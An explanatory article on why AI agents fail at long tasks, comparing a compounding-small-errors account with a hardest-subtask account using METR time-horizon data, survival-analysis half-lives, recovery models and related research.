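# Why AI agents fail at long tasks: many small errors or one hard subtask

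## What needs explaining when AI agents fail at long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Agents finish short tasks far more often than long ones, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. One explanation, the step-counting account, is that a long task consists of many small pieces of work, each with a small, independent chance of an error that ruins the whole attempt, so the risk of failure grows with the number of pieces. The competing explanation, called the hardest-subtask account or weakest-link view, is that the agent handles most of a long task easily but fails at one or a few parts near or beyond the limit of its ability. Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

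### Runs, steps and subtasks

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools and keeps track of state. In METR's basic harness, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

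One of METR's tasks takes people 56 minutes. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first command to the submitted answer. METR scores each run as a success or a failure. A step is a small unit of work within a run, such as opening a file or writing one line of reasoning about what a field means. A subtask is a part of the task that has its own requirement and may take many steps. Working out the rules is one subtask, and writing a script that applies them to every record is another. An agent could write flawless Python and still miss a rule that appears in only one of the examples.

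An agent can make a mistake without ruining the run. In a debugging run from the same paper, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, created duplicate methods while trying to fix that, and finally rewrote the whole file from scratch. Recovery means noticing and repairing an error before it ruins the run. The per-step error rate is the chance that a step goes wrong in a way that ruins the run, so it excludes errors that the agent repairs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, which leaves agents a lot of room to recover.

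The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run partly reflects its errors. In one run, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The error rate per step also depends on what counts as a step. METR's David Rein said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from September 2025, that agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a good deal of reasoning before each. If an agent fails half its runs and every action is equally risky, 50 actions imply a fatal error rate of about 1.4% per action, and 10 actions imply about 6.7%. The same agent's error rate on the same task would be much smaller if measured per line of reasoning.

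Task length is usually measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and is always shorter.

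To estimate these, METR needs tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues combined 66 single-step questions that take people 1 to 30 seconds, software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours (HCAST), and a few eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems (RE-Bench). The first version had 170 tasks, and in January METR (2026) expanded it to 228, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more.

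METR then times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. It leaves out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on. This probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed more than half of their attempts at them. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks, METR has only estimates rather than human timings. In a post on its statistical model, METR (2026) reckons that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. The measure of length is therefore least precise for long tasks, where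 agents fail most.

Each agent attempts each task several times, typically eight. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets a threshold that stands for human performance and counts anything below it as failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, to each agent's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit. The formula is easier to read as odds:

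$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

When $t = h$, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. A factor of 5 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86, and an agent with that slope should still succeed in about 12% of runs on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

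The curve resembles item response theory, a tool from educational testing that places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. A person tends to answer a question correctly when their ability exceeds its difficulty. The standard version estimates each question's difficulty from the answers people give, whereas METR sets each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take. Two tasks that take people equally long therefore get the same predicted success rate, even if they require different skills.

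### Longer tasks are also harder tasks

The shortest example that Kwa and colleagues give takes three seconds and involves picking out the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". Their eight-hour example is to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to write custom CUDA kernels (programs for graphics processors), keep all the tool's functionality, and aim for a thirtyfold speedup.

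The trading tool involves more steps. It is also harder, because it requires knowledge of parallel programming that answering file-name questions doesn't. An agent that fails at it may have made a mistake in one of many routine edits, or it may not have known how to get beyond a fivefold speed-up. Comparing success on the two tasks won't show which happened, because they differ in both the number of steps and the difficulty of the hardest part.

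Human time is meant to capture something closer to the number of steps. Rein said the aim was to factor out expertise, and that one intuition for what is left is "the number of actions" a task requires, though he called that notion mushy. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had pointed out that people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need perhaps a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long for that, yet the equation seems harder. METR's suite has similar tasks. In one, the goal is to find a collision (two different inputs with the same output) in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, and Rein thought this relied more on expertise than on serial action.

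Other task properties also rise with length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether an early mistake is irreversible or whether the agent lacks a way to check its answer. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicts. They also found that, after accounting for length, different models tend to do better or worse than expected on the same tasks (an average correlation of 0.38). So tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty in ways that several models share. This is called task heterogeneity, or frailty in statistics.

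METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Under this rule, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do it side by side. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This fits METR's (2026) post on the limitations of the horizon, which explains it as the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace at 50% success.

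The rule excludes the bundle of maths problems, which would have been the clearest possible case of failure depending only on the number of steps. An agent that solves each problem 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 right in only 37% of runs, with no problem harder than the rest. In the tasks that remain, later parts depend on earlier ones. That doesn't favour the hardest-subtask account, because one small early error can then spoil everything that follows.

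### Three ways to fail at a single task

The data-conversion task also illustrates what can go wrong within a single task.

The agent may be able to do every part of the task but have a small chance at each step of making a mistake it never notices, such as mistyping a field name. The risk is then spread evenly over the run. Or everything may be routine except for one obscure conversion rule, which the agent spots in some runs and misses in others. Or the rule may depend on an idea that this agent never has, in which case every run fails, even if the rest of the work is correct. Eight runs are often too few to distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that rarely does. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs will fail all eight 43% of the time.

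A task on which the agent sometimes succeeds raises a different problem. Suppose a task has 69 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error. The agent completes it only if every step goes right, so its success rate is

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

Now suppose another task has one subtask that the agent completes half the time, and the other steps are so easy that it never gets them wrong. The success rate is also 50%. Counting successes over more runs doesn't distinguish the two tasks. Over eight runs, each task yields four successes on average, with the same spread around four, as long as the agent has an independent 50% chance of completing the hard subtask in each run.

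Failed runs break down at scattered points in the 69-step task, but always at the same point in the task with the hard subtask. Doubling the number of ordinary steps lowers success on the 69-step task to 25% and leaves the other at 50%. Halving the error rate on ordinary steps raises success on the 69-step task to 71%, again with no effect on the other. Training that helps only with the hard subtask raises success only on the task that contains it. Real tasks can also be mixtures. For example, a task with one subtask that succeeds 70% of the time and 34 steps that each carry a 1% risk of failure also has a success rate of about 50%.

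A 50% success rate across a *group* of tasks is even more ambiguous. It could mean that the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to results from many tasks, so by itself it is consistent with either possibility.

The discussion so far concerns tasks of a single length. To explain why success falls as tasks get longer, the hardest-subtask account also needs a claim about how the number and difficulty of hard subtasks change with length. Suppose every hour of work adds one subtask that the agent manages half the time. Success would then be 50% at one hour, 25% at two and about 6% at four, the same decline that many small errors would produce. If longer tasks also contain harder subtasks, the decline depends on how quickly the difficulty of the hardest one rises with length. If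 the extra hours add only routine work around the same obstacle, success shouldn't fall. The answer may also depend on who builds the tasks. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, so the link between length and difficulty in its suite need not hold for work in general.

Forecasters extrapolate the past growth of time horizons to estimate when agents will finish projects that take people months. If many small errors cause most failures, each further doubling of the horizon requires roughly halving the per-step error rate. If a few hard subtasks cause most failures, an agent that learned to do those subtasks could suddenly be able to finish much longer tasks.

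## How would many small errors make long tasks fail?

Suppose every step of a task carries the same small chance $e$ of a fatal error, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The agent gets through one step with probability $1-e$, through two with probability $(1-e)^2$, and through all $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

This product rule is the step-counting account in its simplest form. To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate of $q$, set the right-hand side equal to $q$ and solve for $n$:

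$$n_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-e)}$$

At an error rate of 1% per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, the 80% horizon is 22, and the 99% horizon is 1. Halving the error rate to 0.5% about doubles them, to 138, 44 and 2. This is because $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$ when $e$ is small, which makes every horizon roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. The 50% horizon, for example, is about $0.69/e$. The approximation is poor for large error rates. Cutting $e$ from 50% to 25% lengthens the 50% horizon from 1 step to 2.4.

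Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and drew an optimistic conclusion from it. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets one step right half the time would need step accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% to double that length four times, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the one before.

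### From steps to a half-life

A step has no natural size, which makes $e$ awkward to measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring length in human time. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Here it means the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of completing a task of $t$ minutes is

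$$S(t) = \exp(-\lambda t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Radioactive atoms decay along the same curve. $T_{50}$, the agent's 50% time horizon, is therefore its half-life.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first set of results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If that is a half-life, the model has about a 1.2% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. It should succeed on 25% of tasks that take people about two hours and 6% of those that take four, because doubling the length squares the success rate. Its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its half-life, or 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15 minutes. By Ord's figures, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, which is less than a minute for this model.

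If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of completing a task doesn't depend on how finely one divides it. Ord's example is an hour's work, which one can treat as a single task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as a twenty-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the parts gives the same success rate for the whole hour in every case.

The model also explains why an agent is less likely to complete a two-day task than a one-day task, even if the second day's work is no harder. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right, though it is no more likely to fail on Tuesday than on Monday. Because the hazard rate is constant, an agent three hours into a task is as likely to get through the next hour without failing as one that has just started. Ord thought this would be surprising in something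 that reasons.

### What the half-life implies about the cause

Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He inferred from this fit in 2025 that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called this indirect evidence, and he claimed only that the hazard rate was *roughly* constant on METR's tasks. In February 2026 he accepted that hazard rates probably decline over a task.

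The inference about subtasks supports the step-counting account less than it may seem to. The curve is the same however the task is divided, so it can't show how large or how hard the parts are. Suppose an agent meets dangerous spots at random, on average twelve per hour of human time, and has a 5% chance of failing at each. Its success rate will be about 55% on one-hour tasks and 30% on two-hour tasks. Now suppose another agent meets an average of only 0.6 dangerous spots per hour but fails at every one. Its success rates are the same, because the hazard rate in both cases is 0.6 per hour. The second agent fails because some tasks contain a subtask it can't do, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. It never makes a careless slip, yet Ord's description, in which failing any subtask fails the task, is true of both agents.

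### Where the product rule breaks down

The product rule assumes that every step is necessary, that all steps are equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers.

Assuming that every action must succeed makes a task look more fragile than it is, because many steps aren't necessary. An agent looking for a setting may open five files when one would do, and an error in reading the other four doesn't affect the result. Or there may be two ways to get the same result. If each way fails 1% of the time, independently, and the agent can tell when one has failed, then both fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

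When errors are rare and independent, the chance of completing a task of fixed length depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks, however they are divided among the steps. A hundred steps with a 1% risk each give a success rate of 36.6%, and so do fifty steps at 0.5% followed by fifty at 1.5%. The division matters more when the task gets longer. If most of the risk is in a few steps, adding routine steps barely lowers the success rate. In the extreme case, a single step has a 63% chance of failure and the others have none, which is the hardest-subtask account.

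Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, applied this idea to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. They divide the $n$ tokens of a text into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

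They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, a text of 1,000 tokens comes out right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. They also hypothesize that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing, so that success no longer declines exponentially. If the share stayed at 9%, $k$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and success would still decline exponentially, though more slowly. At 10,000 tokens, 900 key tokens would leave a success rate of about 0.01%, while a fixed 90 would leave it at 40%. They are synthesizing other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

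Risk can also differ from task to task, and this does change the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks in a suite and two hours on the other half. It succeeds on 48% of tasks at one hour and 28% at two. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, the two-hour figure would be 48% squared, or 23%. Most of the longer tasks the agent completes are the easier ones, so the hazard rate appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote that a suite of mixed difficulty could hide the constant hazard rate he was looking for.

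An average error rate is a poor guide to how often long tasks succeed unless one also knows whether the errors tend to occur in the same runs. If a task has 100 steps and each goes fatally wrong in 1% of runs, 37% of runs succeed when the errors are independent. When all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% succeed, and when every run has exactly one error, at a random step, none do. More realistically, an agent might misread its instructions in one run out of ten, go wrong at 10% of the steps in that run, and make no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of its runs succeed.

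### How recovery lengthens the horizon

Some theoretical work still rules out recovery from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference answer, and assumes that this distance never shrinks as tokens are added to both. For code, the paper allows the distance to be the number of failed tests. But a coding agent can reduce that number by running the tests and then editing its program, which is a large part of what such agents do.

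A small model with three states shows how much recovery matters. A run is *on track* while it contains no unrepaired mistake. It is *in error* if it contains a mistake that the agent could still repair. It has *failed* once repair is impossible, for example because the agent has deleted the only copy of the data. At each step, an agent that is on track slips into error with probability $a$. An agent in error repairs the mistake with probability $r$, ruins the run with probability $d$, and otherwise stays in error. The run counts as a success if the agent is on track at the end. Write $x_n$ for the chance of being on track after $n$ steps and $y_n$ for the chance of being in error. Then

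$$x_{n+1} = (1-a)\,x_n + r\,y_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = a\,x_n + (1-r-d)\,y_n$$

Given enough time, the agent repairs a share $r/(r+d)$ of its mistakes. The rate of *fatal* errors is therefore roughly

$$e \approx a \cdot \frac{d}{r+d}$$

as long as mistakes are rare and the agent repairs them, or ruins the run, fairly quickly. The table shows the horizons for an agent that slips at 1% of its steps and stays in error for two steps on average.

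| Share of mistakes repaired | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69 | 22 |
| 50% | 138 | 43 |
| 90% | 687 | 209 |
| 99% | about 6,870 | about 2,080 |

The agent in the last row makes mistakes as often as the agent in the first, but its 50% horizon is a hundred times as long. Repairing 95% of mistakes instead of 90% has about the same effect as halving the mistake rate. So under the step-counting account, horizons can grow because agents make fewer mistakes or because they repair more of them. However, the 99% horizon is one step in every row, because the agent has no time to repair a mistake in the final step.

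If no mistake were ever irreversible ($d = 0$), success would level off at $r/(r+a)$ as tasks got longer. This is 98% for an agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps and has a 50% chance of repairing it at each later step. But in a real task, an agent can usually do something irreversible, if only by submitting a wrong answer. Repair may also get harder as mistakes accumulate, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains some.

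The same model casts doubt on Ord's inference that agents recover poorly, because it shows that success can decline exponentially even when agents recover well. An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds half the time at 687 steps and 25% of the time at twice that length, as a constant hazard rate predicts. Its success rate at each length is almost the same as that of an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and never repairs one.

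Ord also considered recovery because of a comparison with people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. Another explanation Ord gave is that the human results pool people of different ability. The group's success rate would then decline more slowly than an exponential, even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

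Reading the runs gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues found that in 31% of 95 failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a deviation but no response removed the problem. Agents can therefore fail to recover even after a warning. The sample can't be used to estimate how often they recover, because it contains only failures, and a run that an agent rescued would probably have succeeded.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

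Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Meta and New York University, made the product rule well known by using it from 2023 to argue against autoregressive language models. These models produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He proposed a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions.

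The formula goes to zero for any fixed $e$, but how soon depends on how small $e$ is. At one error per million tokens, an answer of 100,000 tokens would still be right 90% of the time. The argument therefore needs an error rate that is substantial as well as constant, and LeCun's slide gave no figure. In an interview the same month, available in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the model might be biased toward the truth, since the training data presumably contain a lot of it. LeCun replied that training can cover most of the questions people commonly ask but only a tiny part of all possible prompts. That is a reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can't correct its errors.

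Critics had pointed out this gap in 2023. One commenter (the writer Gwern, according to Arbuzov and colleagues) raised it under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, using the example of models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which the formula doesn't allow. Another participant answered that the longer a model writes, the further its text drifts from its training data, and that it will have seen few examples of how to recover. He expected grammar to stay correct at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. He expected scientific papers to be harder, because scientists don't publish the mistakes they made along the way. On this view, a model's ability to recover depends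 on whether its training data show people recovering.

Results from later reasoning models supported the critics. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. R1, the version that reasons first, managed over 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. All of these models are autoregressive, so if every extra token added a chance of an unrecoverable error, writing out the reasoning should have made them worse. LeCun nevertheless showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slide now included the words "assuming independence of errors", which the Harvard slide had lacked. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda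 (2026) considers the algebra sound but says it still has to be tested whether errors are independent and unrecoverable when models work with a verifier, a program that checks their output.

### What *Faith and Fate* found

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun's slide cited, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The researchers drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results and checked every result. Almost all the results in the early layers were correct, but the share of correct results fell towards zero in later layers. Most of the wrong results there came from a correct operation on a wrong input, which means earlier errors had carried forward, much as the step-counting account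 would predict.

Dziri and colleagues also proved two versions of the compounding argument. One is essentially the product rule. The other allows a chance $c$ of returning to the right answer after an error, and success then levels off at no more than $c/(c+e)$, the same formula as in the three-state model when no mistake is irreversible. They assumed that $c$ is far smaller than $e$, which brings the limit close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for a model that can return to the right number only by luck, but less so for an agent that checks its work, and they recommended methods that let a model refine its output.

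Some of Dziri and colleagues' results are hard to explain by small independent errors. After they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. If errors were compounding steadily, accuracy should decline gradually as problems get larger, rather than drop sharply just beyond the sizes in the training data. They concluded that the models were largely matching patterns from training and had not learned a general procedure. In one multiplication setting, 82% of the correct final answers followed from working that contained at least one error, so the intermediate steps didn't all have to be correct for the answer to be correct.

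*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that compounding errors are only part of the worry about models that predict the next token. Compounding errors explain how a model can fail to carry out a plan, but a model may never have learned to plan in the first place. For example, a model without a procedure for multiplying large numbers won't get much better at it by making fewer slips.

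## How would one hard subtask make long tasks fail?

Suppose a task consists of $n$ subtasks, each with its own difficulty, and let $F(x)$ be the share of all subtasks whose difficulty is $x$ or less. The agent has an ability $a$ on the same scale. It completes every subtask with a difficulty up to $a$ and fails every harder one, so it completes the task only if the hardest subtask is within its ability:

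$$\max(D_1, \dots, D_n) \le a$$

This is the hardest-subtask account in its strictest form. The largest of several numbers is at most $a$ exactly when all of them are. If the difficulties $D_1, \dots, D_n$ are independent draws from $F$, the agent therefore completes a share of tasks equal to

$$P(\text{success}) = P(D_1 \le a) \times \dots \times P(D_n \le a) = F(a)^n$$

Setting $e = 1 - F(a)$ turns this into $(1-e)^n$, the same product rule as in the step-counting account. Here $e is the share of subtasks that are out of the agent's reach, rather than the chance that a step goes fatally wrong. If 1% of subtasks are out of reach, the agent completes about half of the tasks that have 69 subtasks.

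The two accounts also give horizons of the same form. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives a horizon roughly inversely proportional to the per-step error rate, and under the hard-subtask account the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-F(a))$ subtasks. If each hour of human time adds $r$ subtasks, the probability of success on a $t$-hour task is $F(a)^{rt}$, which has a constant hazard rate of $-r \ln F(a)$. The hard-subtask account therefore also produces the half-life curve that Ord fitted to METR's results.

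### Identical curves, different tasks

The formulas are the same, but the probabilities refer to different things. With many small errors, the agent has a 50% chance of completing each 69-step task. Under the strict hardest-subtask account, half of the 69-subtask tasks contain something the agent can't do. It always fails those and always completes the rest, so 50% is the chance that a randomly chosen task is one it can do.

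Retrying a failed task is therefore useless under the strict account, but doing one subtask for the agent can be very effective. In about 70% of the 69-subtask tasks that this agent fails, there is exactly one subtask it can't do, and a person who did that subtask would turn the failure into a success. This stops working for much longer tasks. A task with 690 subtasks contains on average seven that the agent can't do, so "one hard subtask" describes failures near the agent's horizon better than failures far beyond it.

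The number $n$ is not the number of actions in a run. Wang and colleagues describe a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent made only two changes to the outside world, and those were what mattered. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes a similar distinction by defining a task's length as the smallest number of effective actions that an ideal agent would need. By this definition, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one part of a simple task is repeatedly failing at a short task.

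Treating the difficulties of subtasks as independent is a strong assumption, as it was for errors. The subtasks of a cryptography problem mostly require cryptography, so an agent that can do one of them can probably do the next. Suppose 1% of subtasks are too hard for the agent and a task has 100 of them. If their difficulties are independent, the agent completes 37% of such tasks. If the subtasks come in ten groups of ten, and all subtasks in a group are equally difficult, it completes 90%, because there are only ten independent chances to fail.

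### Weibull's chain

The idea is older than AI agents. In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull published a statistical theory of why large pieces of brittle material tend to break under less stress than small pieces of the same material. He treated a piece as a chain of small elements that breaks when its weakest element does. If $G(x)$ is the chance that one element breaks under load $x$, a chain of $n$ elements holds with probability

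$$[1 - G(x)]^n$$

A longer chain is weaker, even though its links are no worse, because it has more chances to include a weak one. Similarly, a longer task has more chances to include a very hard subtask. The agent's ability is fixed while the difficulty of the subtasks varies, so the outcome depends on the hardest subtask, as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link.

Weibull also assumed a particular form for the strength of the links, which makes the probability that a chain of $n$ links holds under load $x$ equal to $\exp[-n(x/x_0)^m]$. If $m$ is 10, doubling the number of links lowers the load the chain can bear by about 7%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that several analysts have fitted "Weibull curves" to agents' success rates. In those curves the exponent applies to task length, whereas in Weibull's chain it applies to the load, and the chance of holding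 at any given load falls exponentially with the number of links.

Economists have a similar pair of rules for production. In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), output depends on the product of the workers' chances of doing their jobs properly, so improving any worker's chance raises output. In Wassily Leontief's production function, output depends on the minimum, the input in shortest supply relative to what the process needs, so adding more of any other input doesn't raise output.

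### How quickly the hardest subtask gets harder

A longer task contains more draws from $F$, so its hardest subtask tends to be harder. How much harder depends on the tail of $F$, which describes how common very hard subtasks are. The table gives the expected difficulty of the hardest subtask for three distributions: the normal, which has a thin tail; the exponential, which has a somewhat thicker one; and a Pareto distribution, in which the share of subtasks harder than $x$ is $1/x^2$, which has a heavy tail.

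| Number of subtasks | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

For the normal distribution, the maximum difficulty grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so each tenfold increase in length adds less than the one before. For the exponential, it grows like $\ln n$, so each tenfold increase adds about 2.3. For this Pareto distribution, it grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 3.2. If difficulty has an upper limit, an agent whose ability exceeds that limit never fails, however long the task.

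If subtask difficulty has a thin tail, doubling a task's length raises the ability it requires by less when the task is already long. To complete half of all tasks, an agent needs 0.33 standard deviations more ability for 20 subtasks than for 10, but only 0.19 more for 2,000 than for 1,000. The post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* reports a related argument that horizons should grow faster than exponentially because difficulty differs much more among short tasks than among long ones.

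However, whether the tail is thin or heavy depends on the units of difficulty. If $D$ follows the exponential distribution in the table, $e^{D/2}$ follows the Pareto distribution, so the two columns could describe the same tasks on two scales. Rescaling the agent's ability in the same way leaves every success and failure unchanged. A claim that the tail is thin or heavy is therefore meaningful only when combined with a claim about how ability grows on that scale, for example with each year or each doubling of computing power.

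### Sourbut's pool of requirements

In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) applies this reasoning to METR's results. He treats each task as a roughly random set of requirements drawn from a large pool for its field. Each requirement takes people some extra time, so the time they need for a task roughly reflects how many requirements it has. An agent's knowledge, tools and chances to retry determine which requirements it can meet. Sourbut interprets the hazard rate in Ord's model as the fraction of the pool that the agent can't yet meet.

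Sourbut's example is an agent that can meet 98% of requirements. It completes half of the tasks with 34 requirements and 36% of those with 50. We can't tell in advance whether a new task contains a requirement from the other 2%, but we can predict the success rate for tasks of that length. His best guess is that the agent has less experience with the 2%. An agent rarely goes far wrong on a subtask if it has seen many similar ones in training, but it often gets stuck if it has seen only a few that were vaguely similar.

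Sourbut finds it suggestive that one number per agent explains so much of the variation in success, and he reads the fit as a sign that agents don't generalise unusually well beyond what they have practised. But the same small risk at every step would fit equally well. He also notes that longer tasks might differ from larger draws. They may be easier than the model predicts because they contain more repetition or offer more alternative routes, or harder because someone has to plan and coordinate all the parts.

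A commenter on the post asked how to tell whether the agent fails the same subtasks every time. A fixed subset of the pool may be impossible for it, or all subtasks may be alike, each with a small chance of an unrecoverable error. The commenter proposed checking whether agents' pass rates on individual tasks lie strictly between zero and one. Sourbut's definition allows for both possibilities, since he counts an agent as having "some chance" on borderline subtasks, where it may find the right approach in one run and get stuck repeating itself in another.

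### Hard subtasks that sometimes succeed

To allow for borderline subtasks, replace the sharp cut-off at $a$ with an S-shaped curve. The agent completes a subtask of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(a-d)}}$$

where $s$ sets how abruptly success gives way to failure. The agent has an even chance when the difficulty equals its ability. Making $s$ very large brings back the strict version, while giving all subtasks the same difficulty produces the step-counting account, with an equal risk everywhere. The two accounts are therefore extreme cases of one model.

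Across many tasks, the success rate is still $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is now the average chance of failure over the pool. The table compares three pools with the same 1% average, for tasks with 69 subtasks.

| Pool of subtasks | Average success | Tasks that always succeed | Tasks that never succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every subtask fails in 1% of runs | 50% | none | none |
| 2% of subtasks fail in half of runs, the others never | 50% | 25% | none |
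| 1% of subtasks fail in every run, the others never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the pool in the middle row, the agent has an even chance of completing another 35% of tasks, which each contain one borderline subtask, and lower chances on the rest. Real agents could well behave this way. Zhao shows that a suite in which every task always or never succeeds is a limiting case of a more general model, and that only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this model from the alternatives.

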